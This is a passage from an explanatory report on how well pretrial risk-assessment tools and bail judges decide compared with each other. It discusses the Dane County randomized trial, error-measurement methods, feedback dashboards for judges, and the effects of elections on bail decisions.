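Even where the law has a single aim, misconduct can include both missed hearings and assaults. A judge who cares most about violence might accept more missed hearings to prevent a few assaults, and would look bad on a measure that counts both equally. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. They also compared results within groups of defendants defined by race, age, education and seriousness of charge. In each group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool, so favoring one of these groups over another cannot explain most of the result.

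No such check covers everything a judge might reasonably weigh. Two defendants may pose the same risk, but one of them could lose custody of a child if jailed. If the judge releases that parent and jails someone slightly safer, the misconduct rate goes up a little, and the data don't show the benefit to the child.

Money bail also complicates the measurement, because the study counted defendants as released if they paid and as detained if they didn't. A judge who set bail expecting the defendant to pay it is therefore credited or blamed for an outcome that depended on whether the defendant could afford it.

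### Arrests partly measure policing

Rearrest is a flawed measure of what released people do, because it also depends on where police patrol. Suppose that in each of two neighborhoods, 10 of every 100 released people commit a minor drug offense. Police patrol the first neighborhood heavily and catch six of the ten, but they catch only two in the second. A released person from the first neighborhood is then three times as likely to be rearrested for the same behavior.

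Quasi-random assignment does not solve this. Even if two judges receive the same mix of defendants, the one more willing to release people from the heavily policed neighborhood will have a higher recorded misconduct rate. That judge could lower the rate by jailing more of them, even though they are no more likely to offend. A tool trained on arrests would tend to make the same mistake, and would be rated accurate because it correctly predicted arrests.

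Missed court dates are a better measure than rearrests when policing varies, because a court knows for itself who came to a hearing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recommend putting more trust in outcomes that don't depend on police resources. Their advice matters for the mid-Atlantic study because the great majority of the misconduct there was rearrest alone. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, so differences in policing probably don't explain the main finding. Missed hearings are still an imperfect measure, since the count may include people who were in the hospital that day.

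### Courts where assignment is not close to random

The method works only if judges receive comparable cases, and in many courts they don't. One judge may hear all the domestic violence cases, another may cover a rural district, and a third may take whatever arrives at night. If the domestic violence judge's defendants have a higher misconduct rate, the cause could be the judge's decisions or the type of cases.

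Before relying on the figures, a court can check whether lenient and strict judges received defendants with similar ages, charges and records within the same courtroom and period, as researchers typically do. The Crime Lab study ran this check for New York, after dropping courtroom shifts with too few cases or only one judge. Finding similar defendants is reassuring but not conclusive, because the judges' cases could still differ in ways nobody recorded.

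Without comparable cases, it is hard to tell from the data which judges did worse than the tool. Angelova and colleagues calculated that if they had ignored how judges were assigned and allowed for everything the people in jail might have done if released, the share of judges doing worse than the tool could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Comparing the actual misconduct rate among defendants a judge released with the rate the tool predicted does not reliably show whether the judge's departures were right, because the predictions may be out of date. A randomized trial like the one in Dane County, Wisconsin, creates comparable groups, but it tests the effect of showing judges a score, not whether one judge's departures were right.

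A court with several bail judges can set up the comparison it needs by assigning cases by rota and recording who was on duty. This costs little, but the court would have to wait a few years for enough cases. A county with only one bail judge has nobody to compare that judge with, and would have to learn what it could from the files of individual departures.

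## The Dane County trial of giving judges the score

Even a county with only one bail judge can test whether a risk score helps that judge, by showing the score in some cases and withholding it in others. Dane County, Wisconsin, did this from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court commissioners there act as judges at the first hearing, and one of them, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases in the trial.

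The Access to Justice Lab, a research group at Harvard Law School, ran the trial with the county. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) describe the design in an interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*. If the case number was even, county staff printed a sheet with the person's Public Safety Assessment scores, the facts they were based on and the county's recommendation, and gave copies to the commissioner and both lawyers. If the number was odd, the software did not let staff print a sheet. The court clerk usually read out the case number at the start of the hearing, so anyone in the room could notice a mistake. The two groups were closely matched on race, gender, age, charge and scores.

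Hanson's main choice was between a signature bond and cash bail. A person with a signature bond leaves jail without paying anything and owes money only after missing court or breaking another condition. The county rarely collects that money. A person with cash bail has to deposit the full amount before leaving, because Wisconsin has no commercial bail bond companies. State law also allows detention without bail, but nobody used the procedure because it is so burdensome. Hanson could therefore keep someone in jail only by setting bail too high to pay. Her choice did not always determine who went home, since some people paid their cash bail and some with signature bonds stayed in jail because of an immigration hold or another case.

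The researchers planned to follow each person for two years, counting missed court dates, new arrests, new arrests for violence and days in jail before the case ended.

### What the first year showed

The interim report covers 2,262 cases from the first year. Hanson gave signature bonds in 68.9% of cases with the sheet and 71.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But he did respond to the scores, giving more signature bonds with the sheet to people who scored 2 or 3 out of 6 for new arrests, and fewer to people who scored 4 or higher. These changes largely canceled out in the overall rate.

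Greiner and colleagues found no significant difference in missed court dates, new arrests, days in jail or several measures of racial fairness. They also warn that they had too few cases to rule out differences that would matter. The share of people missing court, for example, could have moved by as much as 3.5 percentage points in either direction.

The sheet reportedly made bail amounts more uniform, cutting their variance roughly in half. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two bails of $1 million, the largest amount in the data, would be enough to produce the whole difference if both were among the cases without a sheet.

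Hanson told the researchers that he looked first at the sheet's score for missing court and at any hearings the person had missed in the past two years, then at whether the person had a pending case, and then at the score for new arrests. He gave little weight to the violence flag, which he thought too coarse. He also relied less on the recommendation, because he suspected that it came from a rushed debate about community standards. Still, he called the assessment "the best tool I have" and believed it improved his decisions. When a researcher asked, he said he would be "astonished" if the sheet had no effect on missed hearings, new arrests or time in jail.

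### How the trial gets around missing outcomes

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used the trial to compare errors directly, because a difference in arrests or jail days does not by itself show whether a judge's decisions got better. The analysis included only first arrests, 1,891 cases in all, so that Hanson would be less likely to remember a person's scores from an earlier hearing.

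The researchers count two kinds of error. If the outcome of interest is a new arrest, one error is giving a signature bond to someone whom police then arrest again. The other is setting cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. The second error cannot be observed because of the selective labels problem.

Random assignment removes the problem when the aim is only to compare the two groups. Suppose each group has 100 people. Without the sheet, the judge gives 75 people signature bonds, of whom 20 are rearrested and 55 are not. With the sheet, the judge gives 72 people signature bonds, of whom 16 are rearrested and 56 are not.

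The case number determined each person's group, so both groups should contain about the same number of people per 100 who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows that number. If it is 60, the judge set unnecessary cash bail for five people without the sheet (60 minus 55) and four with it (60 minus 56). If it is 70, the figures are 15 and 14. Either way, the sheet prevented one unnecessary cash bail. It also prevented four releases that ended in a new arrest, so the judge made five fewer errors per 100 people.

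In general, the change in errors is

ΔR = Δp₁₀ − ℓ × Δp₀₀

Here p₁₀ is the share of all cases in which a person got a signature bond and was arrested again, and p₀₀ is the share in which a person got a signature bond and was not arrested again. Δ is the value with the sheet minus the value without it. The weight ℓ is how bad an unnecessary cash bail is compared with a release that ends in a new arrest. In the example, ℓ is 1 and ΔR is −4 − 1, or −5 per 100 people. Once a court has chosen ℓ, it can calculate ΔR from the outcomes it has observed.

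The method assumes that the sheet affects defendants' behavior only by changing the kind of bond they get. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that this assumption would fail if a judge told defendants about the recommendation and that changed their behavior. In Dane County, Hanson usually mentioned the sheet when he announced his decision, and a staff member often brought it up if nobody else had. The sheet could also affect behavior through supervision. When Hanson referred someone to the county's pretrial office without setting a supervision level, the office followed the sheet's recommended level in even-numbered cases and used its own judgment in odd-numbered ones. If closer supervision changes defendants' behavior, the comparison mixes that effect with the effect of Hanson's bond decisions.

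The method's definition of an error is also debatable. It counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit misconduct on a signature bond, even if that person would also commit misconduct after cash bail. The first analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), distinguished defendants whose misconduct a harsher decision would prevent from those who would commit misconduct either way and those who would not commit any. These categories are closer to what a judge wants to know, but they require stronger assumptions because nobody can observe how the same person behaves after both decisions.

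### More agreement, no clear drop in errors

In an earlier draft of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reported how often the decisions matched the recommendations in each group.

| | Sheet withheld | Sheet shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions matching the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond recommendations followed | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Cash bail recommendations followed | 43.3% | 51.6% |
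| Cases in which the judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the sheet raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly two to ten points. The decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases even when Hanson had not seen it, so a court that knew only the 75.5% alignment rate with the sheet would have greatly overestimated the tool's influence.

The sheet changed who got cash bail but hardly changed how many people got it. With or without the sheet, about seven in ten departures from the recommendation were more lenient.

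Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error or in the total, whether for the whole group or for men, women, white people or non-white people. When they split the cases by recommendation, they found no clear sign that the sheet made the judge better at choosing when to depart from its recommendation.

They describe these estimates as relatively precise, but a simple comparison of total errors between two groups this size has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large improvement, but it could easily have missed an improvement of two or three points.

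The trial may also understate the tool's effect on Hanson's decisions. He said that as he got used to it, he became better at guessing what a withheld sheet would have shown. If he had learned from the tool which facts to look for, his decisions would have changed in both groups, and comparing the groups would not reveal that change. The trial measures what a sheet adds for a judge who already knows the tool. The effect might be bigger in a court that has never used one, or the judges there might ignore it.

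Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched for the cases in which showing the recommendation would help most. Their best rule showed it only for people with a violence flag and fairly high scores for missing court and new arrests. That rule would reduce errors by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the recommendation.

### Why the tool alone can only be bounded

The tool did not set bonds on its own for any group in the trial, but the researchers know what it recommended in every case. They can check those recommendations only where the judge gave a signature bond.

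In the 943 cases without a sheet, the judge gave a signature bond 195 times when the tool recommended cash bail, and the outcomes of those cases are known. The judge also set cash bail 89 times when the tool recommended a signature bond, but those outcomes are missing.

Suppose police arrested a third of the 195 again. Following the tool would then have prevented 65 bad releases and added 130 unnecessary cash bails. Any number of the other 89 people could have been safe to release, so following the tool could have led to anywhere from 24 fewer errors than the judge made (if all 89 were safe) to 154 more (if none were). But it would have led to at least 41 more unnecessary cash bails, however many of the 89 were safe. The data can therefore show that a tool is too harsh without showing whether it makes more errors overall.

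D'Amour (2025), a Google DeepMind researcher, explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that combining the two groups narrows the range. This is because the judge with the sheet released some kinds of people whom the judge without it did not. Getting a single number would require assuming something about the missing outcomes, such as that people given cash bail would have behaved like released people with the same scores.

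The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that always following the tool would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white people. Total errors for non-white people would also have been significantly higher. The researchers found no significant difference in releases that ended in a new arrest.

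For the whole group, the evidence clearly favors the judge only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. Below that ratio, the evidence is inconclusive. In the 2024 draft, the threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent arrests. The evidence did not clearly favor the tool at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

If the two errors are equally bad, cash bail makes sense only for someone whose risk of a new arrest is above 50%. With a weight of 1.78, the risk has to be above 64%. Only 25% of the people in the study had a new arrest, so probably few of them had a risk above even 50%. A tool that recommends cash bail for 36% of people will tend to do badly by this standard, however well it ranks them by risk.

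The researchers also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from Meta, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Its choices were also significantly harsher than the judge's. Llama 3 is now well behind the best models, so this result is weak evidence of what a current one would do.

### Why most judges can still do worse than an algorithm

The trial and Angelova and colleagues' study address different questions, though their results seem to conflict. Angelova and colleagues found that about 90% of bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city did worse than the tool when they departed from it.

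| | Dane County | Mid-Atlantic city |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Public Safety Assessment | The city's own tool |
| Decision-makers | Mostly one commissioner | 62 judges |
| Decision | Signature bond or cash bail | Release or detention |
| Error measured | Releases that ended badly, plus unnecessary cash bail | Misconduct among released people |
| Cut-off used for the tool | The county's actual recommendation | The one that releases as many people as the judge did |

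The cut-off probably matters most. Of the 100 defendants in the previous section, 60 are low-risk (10% would commit misconduct if released) and 40 are high-risk (30% would). Suppose a judge sets cash bail for ten of the low-risk people and releases everyone else, while the tool recommends cash bail for all 40 high-risk people. For simplicity, assume nobody can pay.

| | Judge | Tool's recommendations | Tool limited to ten cash bails |
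|---|---|---|---|
| Released people who commit misconduct | 17 | 6 | 15 |
| Unnecessary cash bails | 9 | 28 | 7 |
| Total errors | 26 | 34 | 22 |

This judge is bad at telling who is risky, and a tool that set bail as often as the judge does would do better. Yet the judge makes fewer errors than the tool's actual recommendations would, because those recommendations are much harsher. The Dane County analysis compares the first two columns, and Angelova and colleagues in effect compared the first and third. So a tool can rank people better than the judge and still make recommendations that the judge is right to reject. A court in that position should change its decision-making framework before it blames the judge.

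Hanson may also have been better than most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city, a minority of whom outperformed the tool. He had more information as well. In Dane County, a prosecutor and a public defender attended every hearing, and the defender could usually tell him about the person's job, family and time in the county. The mid-Atlantic judges mostly decided from a written report.

Comparing cases with and without the sheet also doesn't show whether the tool predicts better than the judge. Dane County's null result and the mid-Atlantic finding could both be correct even if the tools and judges were the same in both places.

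### Holding the policy to account

In slides for a talk also titled *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Imai (2025) suggests that people keep humans in charge of important decisions partly because they want to hold "someone, rather than something, accountable." The trial mainly tests the score rather than the judges. Dane County pays for two full-time staff to produce the scores, and its board can reasonably ask what the county gets in return. A randomized trial is a more reliable way to answer that than comparing the years before and after the county adopted the tool. For example, the county also changed its drug testing rules and introduced text message reminders during the trial, but those changes applied to both groups.

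The trial is much less useful for evaluating Hanson, even though he made most of the decisions. The method works because the unknown number of people who would have stayed out of trouble cancels out when one group's results are subtracted from the other's. That leaves an estimate of how much the sheet changed his errors, but not of how many he made. The difference would be the same whether he was excellent or poor, as long as the sheet didn't change his performance.

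Ben-Michael and colleagues say their approach could also compare different decision-makers. A court would have to assign cases to judges at random, or close to it, and each judge would need to hear a great many cases. If a judge heard 200 cases, half with a sheet and half without, the margin of error for the sheet's effect on that judge would be about 20 percentage points either way.

The lab expected to publish a final report in mid-2022, covering all 30 months. In 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues were still using interim data from about 40% of the enrolled cases, and they described their results as an illustration of the method rather than the trial's final analysis. A county deciding whether to keep its tool should also treat these results as provisional.

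By 2020 the lab had also set up three trials in another state. Those trials assign people rather than cases, so a judge who sees the same person twice gets that person's scores both times or neither time. The judge therefore can't remember scores that the trial later withholds, but can still learn how the tool works. Trials with several judges would also help show how much of the Dane County result was due to the sheet and how much to Hanson.

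## Giving judges private feedback on their own decisions

The sheet in Dane County gave the judge information before a decision, whereas feedback comes afterward. It covers what happened to the people a judge released, and sometimes how the judge's decisions compare with those of other judges. Most judges get little feedback, and what they do get is mainly bad news.

### What judges learn without feedback

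Judges across the country have told the Harvard Kennedy School Government Performance Lab that they are used to hearing about people who break their release conditions or get arrested again. The lab's *Overview for Judges* warns that this can lead them to believe most people on pretrial supervision fail. In the federal courts, 86% of released defendants come to court and commit no new violations, according to U.S. Courts' *Pretrial Release and Detention in the Federal Judiciary*.

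Suppose a judge releases 100 people and 86 of them do well. The 14 failures lead to warrants and violation reports, while the successes show up for court, perhaps in front of a different judge. If the judge hears about all 14 failures but only ten of the successes, failures make up 58% of the outcomes the judge sees, about four times the true rate.

Hearing about every released person would fix that problem, but the judge would still learn nothing about the people in jail. If 100 new judges each release ten people from a group whose true risk of misconduct is 20%, about 12 of the judges will, by chance, see misconduct from four or more of the ten. If those judges then stop releasing people from that group, they will go on believing that the risk is at least 40%, because they no longer release anyone who could prove them wrong. Underestimating the risk corrects itself, since a judge who sees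 no misconduct in the first ten cases keeps releasing people and soon sees some.

Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2017) point out in *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* that political backlash from bad releases also pushes judges toward detention.

Feedback could make judges too reluctant to release defendants. In 1978 Elmer Staats, who ran Congress's auditing agency, recommended that the federal courts tell judges the results of their bail decisions. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research body, objected that the data would show a judge's mistaken releases but not the mistaken detentions, and could make judges "unduly restrictive." Staats (1978) replied in *The Federal Bail Process Fosters Inequities* that judges could compare their detention and missed-court rates with those of other judges who handled similar charges.

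His own figures show how this would work. Northern Ohio's federal court detained about 6% of people charged with drug crimes, and 13% of those it released missed court. Three stricter districts detained 26% to 30%, and 4% to 7% of those they released missed court. So for every 100 defendants, the stricter districts detained about 22 more people and had about eight fewer who missed court. If the defendants were similar, roughly 14 of those 22 would have come to court if released. The defendants may not have been similar, and the Ohio sample contained only about 50 people, but a judge needs other courts' figures to make even this rough comparison.

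### What goes into a feedback system

Judges need to see both their release rates and their misconduct rates, because misconduct rates alone make the strictest judge look best. The feedback report should break down both rates by risk category, or a judge who happens to get riskier defendants will look careless.

Many courts would have trouble producing these figures. Bechtel, Cohen and colleagues note in *Evidence Over Imitation* that some places count the share of hearings that people missed, while others count the share of people who missed any. Someone who misses one hearing out of ten has a 10% miss rate by the first method but counts as a failure by the second. Most pretrial programs track only the people they supervise, and only 37% of programs in a 2009 survey could calculate a rearrest rate.

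The best comparison group for a judge is colleagues who draw cases from the same rota. A national average mixes in places with different crimes and different laws. A comparison with the judge's own past avoids this problem, but it can't show that the judge has always been too strict.

Delay is harder to avoid, because a case may take a year to finish. A court can report sooner by counting only what happens in the first three months after release, though it will miss later problems. The Harvard lab found that judges typically get annual reports, which give them no chance to adjust during the year, but monthly figures for a single judge would mostly be noise.

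Finally, a court has to decide who else sees the report. A judge may find it easier to admit a mistake in private. Feedback that only the judge sees could improve decisions, but it is not accountability in Bovens's sense, because nobody else can ask about the figures.

### A report for one judge

A useful annual report for Ellis, an invented judge whose colleagues receive comparable cases, might contain the following information. Success means that a defendant attends every court date without a new arrest.

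| Risk category | Ellis's cases | Ellis released | Colleagues released | Success among people Ellis released | Success among people colleagues released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 85% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Medium | 120 | 50% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| High | 80 | 30% | 35% | 67% | 65% |

Ellis should look first at the medium-risk row. Out of every 100 medium-risk people, Ellis releases 50, of whom 40 succeed. The colleagues release 75, of whom about 59 succeed. The 25 additional releases produce about 19 more successes and six more failures. Ellis never sees those 19 successes because similar people in Ellis's courtroom stay in jail.

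Given the report, Ellis can no longer defend the detentions by assuming that most of those people would have failed. The report doesn't show that Ellis is wrong, though, because a judge who thinks that freeing 19 people doesn't justify six failures could read it and change nothing. Ellis's success rate is based on only 60 medium-risk releases, so it is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and the report should print that margin beside the figure.

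After the table, the report should list each case in which the judge departed from the recommendation, with the judge's reason and the outcome if the court knows it. Ellis could then open the files on both the cases that went well and those that went badly.

### The federal dashboards

In 1982, Congress required federal pretrial services to "provide information to judicial officers on the results of bail decisions," in words close to Staats's. The requirement is in Title 18, section 3154(9), and its date is in the amendment notes in U.S. Code's *Functions and powers relating to pretrial services* (2023). But until early 2022, a judge who wanted these figures had to ask local officers to compile them by hand. The courts' administrative office then launched interactive dashboards, which Thomas Cohen, an analyst there, describes in *The Pretrial Dashboards* (2023).

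The dashboards contain much of what Ellis's report does. Judges can see what share of defendants they released in each of the five categories of the federal risk tool, and how many of those people missed court, were arrested again or had their release revoked. They can compare these figures with those for the district, the circuit or the country, and filter them by charge, citizenship, race or gender. The filters matter because a judge's raw release rate partly reflects defendants who did not seek release. In one of Cohen's examples, 43% of the detained defendants had consented to detention.

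Judges cannot look up a named colleague's figures. Cohen describes this as a deliberate limit but doesn't explain it. The most likely reason is judicial independence. In 1978 both the administrative office and the Federal Judicial Center told Staats that it would be wrong for them to review judges' decisions. The ordinary officers who write release recommendations have no access to the figures, because the designers worried that officers who knew a judge's history would tailor their advice to it. The feedback is not completely private, however, because chief pretrial officers and their deputies can see the figures for every judge in their district.

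The data are old by the time judges see them. The February 2023 update covered cases that began between October 2011 and September 2021, so the newest was more than 16 months old. Cohen expected the 2024 update to run through September 2023. Newly appointed judges find no data on their own decisions, although they may need feedback most. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) found substantially more bias against Black defendants among inexperienced and part-time bail judges in Miami and Philadelphia.

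Between the February update and early August 2023, only 100 magistrate judges, or 16% of those working full time, opened the dashboards at least once. Nearly half of the 100 came back ten times or more, so some judges clearly found them useful. About 17% of chief pretrial officers and deputies, whose job includes discussing the figures with judges, opened the dashboards.

National training sessions in April and July produced only brief spikes in use of the tool. Local workshops did a little better. Two of a district's ten judges became heavy users after one workshop, and three of 17 did after another. These numbers are disappointing, since the judges' own advisory group had requested the tool. The courts do not appear to have published usage figures since.

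It is also unclear whether the dashboards have changed any decisions. U.S. Courts says the detention rate is falling and credits leadership, open data and a commitment to the law's principles. But it also ran training programs and promoted its risk tool during the same years, and nobody has separated the dashboards' effect from the effects of these other efforts. The dashboards had so few users that their effect was probably small, at least in 2023.

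### Harris County's emails

Judges see a dashboard only if they choose to open it. In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, pretrial staff instead emailed judges every week or two about how people on supervision were doing. The staff also worked with the judges and the Harvard lab to find conditions that served no purpose.

The county reduced supervision for 2,200 people, and the lab reports no change in compliance or rearrest rates during that time. Some of those people no longer had to miss work or find childcare to attend check-ins. The county's pretrial director said judges became "very invested" as they saw the results.

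This is encouraging, but the lab mentions no control group, so it is hard to know how many of these reductions would have happened anyway, or whether rearrests would otherwise have fallen. Staff and outside experts were also looking for conditions to remove, and their help may have mattered more than the figures in the emails. Staats's report has an older example with the same weakness. Detention fell in northern Texas after officials showed judges their rates, and the official in charge thought the figures had helped, but the district had also just gained a new pretrial agency.

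The decision in Harris County was also easier than a bail decision. When a judge relaxes supervision, the person has usually already spent time in the community, and the judge can tighten the conditions again if something goes wrong. The Harvard lab recommends reviewing people who have complied fully for more than 90 days. At a first bail hearing, the judge has no such record of compliance.

Someone must also be able to explain the numbers. Before the lab trained pretrial staff in San Francisco, 42% of participants said they were at least somewhat comfortable explaining data to others. Afterward, 80% did.

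### Dobbie and Yang's experiments

Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, who worked with Angelova on the mid-Atlantic study, have planned several randomized trials of feedback. In a policy paper for Brookings, Dobbie and Yang (2019) judged the evidence strong enough to pilot giving judges and the public more information about judges' performance, but not yet strong enough to do so nationwide.

Their most elaborate plan, described in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials in advance, would give judges local figures on how often white and nonwhite defendants get into trouble after release, a short checklist to slow down their decisions, and regular feedback on their own results by race. The feedback would compare each judge's results with the judge's own past results, those of the best quarter of judges in the area, and a "performance benchmark," meaning the best combination of release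 and good conduct that the recorded facts about defendants would allow.

Picking the best quarter of judges takes a value judgment. If one judge releases 60% of defendants and 92% of those do well, while another releases 85% and 84% of those do well, somebody has to decide how many extra releases make up for one more failure. Officials make the same choice when they set a cut-off in a decision-making framework.

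The project's hypothesis is that racial gaps come from rushed decisions and mistaken beliefs about which defendants are dangerous, according to *Reducing Racial Disparities in Bail Decisions*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials. The Russell Sage Foundation, which awarded the project $170,327, adds in a summary with the same title that the researchers would look separately at judges with the least accurate beliefs. Those judges should change the most if mistaken beliefs cause the gaps.

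Two other registered trials are simpler. Dobbie and Yang (2020), in *Reducing Racial Disparities in Bail Decisions*, planned to combine private feedback with public report cards for about 50 Texas judges. According to the William T. Grant Foundation's summary, the researchers would track whether judges clicked the links in their emails, which would distinguish ineffective feedback from unread feedback. Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Providing Feedback to Judges in Texas and New York*, planned to give private feedback and tips to half of about 180 judges. The registry has no posted results for either trial.

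| Registered plan | Judges receive | Updates about every | Surveys of beliefs in the public plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-part project | Risk by race, a checklist and private feedback | 3 months | Before and after |
| Texas | Public report cards and private feedback | 1 to 3 months | None |
| Texas and New York | Private feedback and tips | 6 months | None |

In January 2026, Dobbie presented the results of a five-year experiment in two court systems. Many judges were wrong about their own release rates and the racial gaps in them. The researchers gave them training and accurate statistics on their court and their own decisions. The judges' beliefs became more accurate, but their release decisions and the gap between white and nonwhite defendants did not change. Dobbie said that changing beliefs would not solve the problem by itself, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Judges' awareness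 of racial bias does not mitigate disparities*.

The experiment probably belongs to the three-part project, whose plan included surveys before and after (AEA RCT Registry) and figures on misconduct by race. But Dobbie and Yang do not seem to have said publicly which registration covers the experiment. The Texas and New York trial can't be ruled out, because those states could be the two court systems and the trial's plan said until a May 2023 edit that judges would receive "all three interventions" (AEA RCT Registry, 2023).

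The link matters because readers could use it to learn how many judges took part. Suppose judges' release rates typically differ from the average by about ten percentage points. A simple comparison of 25 judges who got feedback with 25 who didn't would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. With 90 in each group, it would be about three points. Researchers can narrow these margins by using each judge's earlier record, but a small trial could still miss a useful change.

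Dobbie (2025) had given a talk on the study at Harvard the previous October under the title *The Role of Beliefs in Driving Racial Discrimination*. No paper seems to have followed, and Yang's list of publications did not include one in May 2026. The result still deserves weight because Dobbie and Yang had earlier found suggestive evidence that false stereotypes contributed to racial bias in bail, and they designed these trials in the hope that better information would help.

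### Why accurate beliefs may not change decisions

Correcting a judge's belief about risk changes a decision only if the old and new estimates fall on opposite sides of the judge's cut-off. Suppose a judge sets unaffordable bail whenever they think the risk of misconduct is above 15%. The judge believes a certain group of defendants has a 35% risk, then learns that the true figure is 25%. The judge accepts the correction and answers the next survey correctly, but still sets the same bail because 25% is also above the cut-off.

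That judge no longer makes the kind of prediction mistake that the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) report looked for in New York, so there are none for feedback on outcomes to correct. Changing the judge's cut-off would require an argument about values or a change in the consequences judges face when a release goes wrong.

Private feedback doesn't reduce the risk to a judge's reputation. A judge who learns that 90% of low-risk people succeed still knows that one of the other 10% could end up on the news. The magazine Inquest suggests that this risk affects New York judges in violent felony cases, where they have the most discretion. Kentucky's recommendation, which may have shielded judges somewhat from blame, did change decisions. But Albright found that it widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed it more than others.

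Some of the beliefs that Dobbie corrected may also have had little effect on how judges decide. A judge who learns that they release 60% of nonwhite defendants and 70% of white ones may conclude that the two groups faced different charges. The figure doesn't identify any defendant who should have been released, so the judge can't tell from it what to do differently. And a judge might remember the right number when answering a survey but not think of it during a hearing that lasts a few minutes.

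Feedback also can't supply the alternatives to jail that many Virginia judges found lacking.

### Feedback on whether departures were right

Dobbie's result concerns feedback about release rates, misconduct and race. It is much weaker evidence about feedback on whether a judge's departures from the tool were accurate. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, most judges' departures did worse than the tool. A judge like this could receive a report that showed no problems with release rates or racial gaps and not learn that their departures did worse.

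Feedback on departures from the tool's advice would be more specific. Suppose a judge, like the weaker ones in that study, distrusts defendants who have no phone number, and has detained 40 of them when the tool recommended release. A report could show that colleagues released 200 people with similar scores and no phone number, and that 88% of them came to court, compared with 90% of similar people who had one. The judge would then know to stop relying on the lack of a phone number. A court can produce such a report only if it records departures and the reasons for them, and if its judges receive comparable cases.

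No published trial appears to have tested giving judges private feedback on their own decisions. The performance benchmark in Dobbie and Yang's three-part plan comes closest, because it would show judges whether they could release more people without more misconduct. But it measures a judge's decisions as a whole and doesn't identify which departures from the risk score went wrong.

A trial would also need to measure misconduct among the people released, because release rates alone could miss an improvement. If a judge stops detaining people for lacking a phone and starts detaining a few who have threatened a victim, the release rate might stay the same while misconduct falls.

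Staats's report gives slight evidence that this kind of feedback can change behavior, though among pretrial staff, not judges. In the late 1970s, the federal pretrial agency in Los Angeles checked its own predictions and found that defendants it had labeled high-risk came to court about as often as other defendants. In response, it supervised some of those labeled high-risk less closely.

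## Publishing judges' records and the pressure of elections

A judge can ignore private feedback without consequence. When a court or campaign group publishes statistics on a judge's decisions, it is meant to make the judge take more care, because the judge expects people with some power over their career to read them. They might be voters, the officials who reappoint judges, or a chief judge deciding who sits in criminal court. Lawyers and journalists have less direct power, but they can ask questions in public.

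*The State of Criminal Court Transparency in 2024* (2025), by the campaign groups Scrutinize and Reinvent Albany, repeats their earlier finding that 94% to 99% of New York's criminal court decisions went unpublished. The groups argue that voters and reappointment committees therefore cannot properly evaluate judges who want another term.

### What a published record has to show

If a newspaper printed only the failures among released defendants, a strict judge like Ellis, from the previous section, would look better than more lenient colleagues. A public record therefore needs to include successes, comparisons with similar cases and margins of error, as Ellis's private report does.

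Publishing judges' records rewards accuracy only if readers also care about needless detention and judges cannot improve their figures without improving their decisions. Where these conditions fail, publication may still change judges' decisions, but it could make them harsher or more lenient rather than more accurate.

### Judges before an election

In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) asked whether public scrutiny leads judges to use a risk tool more effectively. They studied bail judges in competitive partisan elections, in which candidates run under party labels. Their online appendix describes 38,953 hearings before 55 judges between November 2016 and July 2019. Seventeen of the judges faced reelection in 2017.

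The tool recommended detention in 20% of cases, and judges released 67% of those defendants anyway, so they had plenty of room to become stricter. Judges facing reelection heard similar cases to the others, with 43% of defendants in both groups facing a felony charge.

The researchers compared how the two groups' decisions changed from quarter to quarter around the vote. Suppose judges facing reelection normally release 68% of people recommended for detention, but only 56% just before the election. Over the same months, the other judges' release rate falls from 67% to 65%. The first group's rate falls by 12 percentage points, but two of those points could reflect something that affected the whole court, such as a rise in crime. The remaining ten points are the estimated effect of the election.

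Those numbers are invented, but the real change was in the same direction. Just before the election, judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterward. If they had come to believe that the tool was right about these defendants, they would probably have kept following it. A court that tracked only alignment rates would have counted the rise before the election as an improvement.

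Misconduct rates changed little. Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny, at least through competitive partisan elections, will not make judges use algorithms more effectively. The evidence on misconduct is weaker, because even well-chosen detentions might have had too small an effect to detect. In the invented example, a ten-point drop in the release rate for a fifth of defendants puts two more people in jail per 100 cases. If 30% of them would have committed misconduct, the rate across all defendants falls by only 0.6 percentage points. The 17 judges heard fewer than 900 cases in a typical quarter, so a quarterly misconduct rate of around 15% would have a margin of error of more than two points.

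The study also tests the effect of elections, which give judges different incentives than publishing good statistics does. A judge who fears an attack ad about one case has little reason to become more accurate overall.

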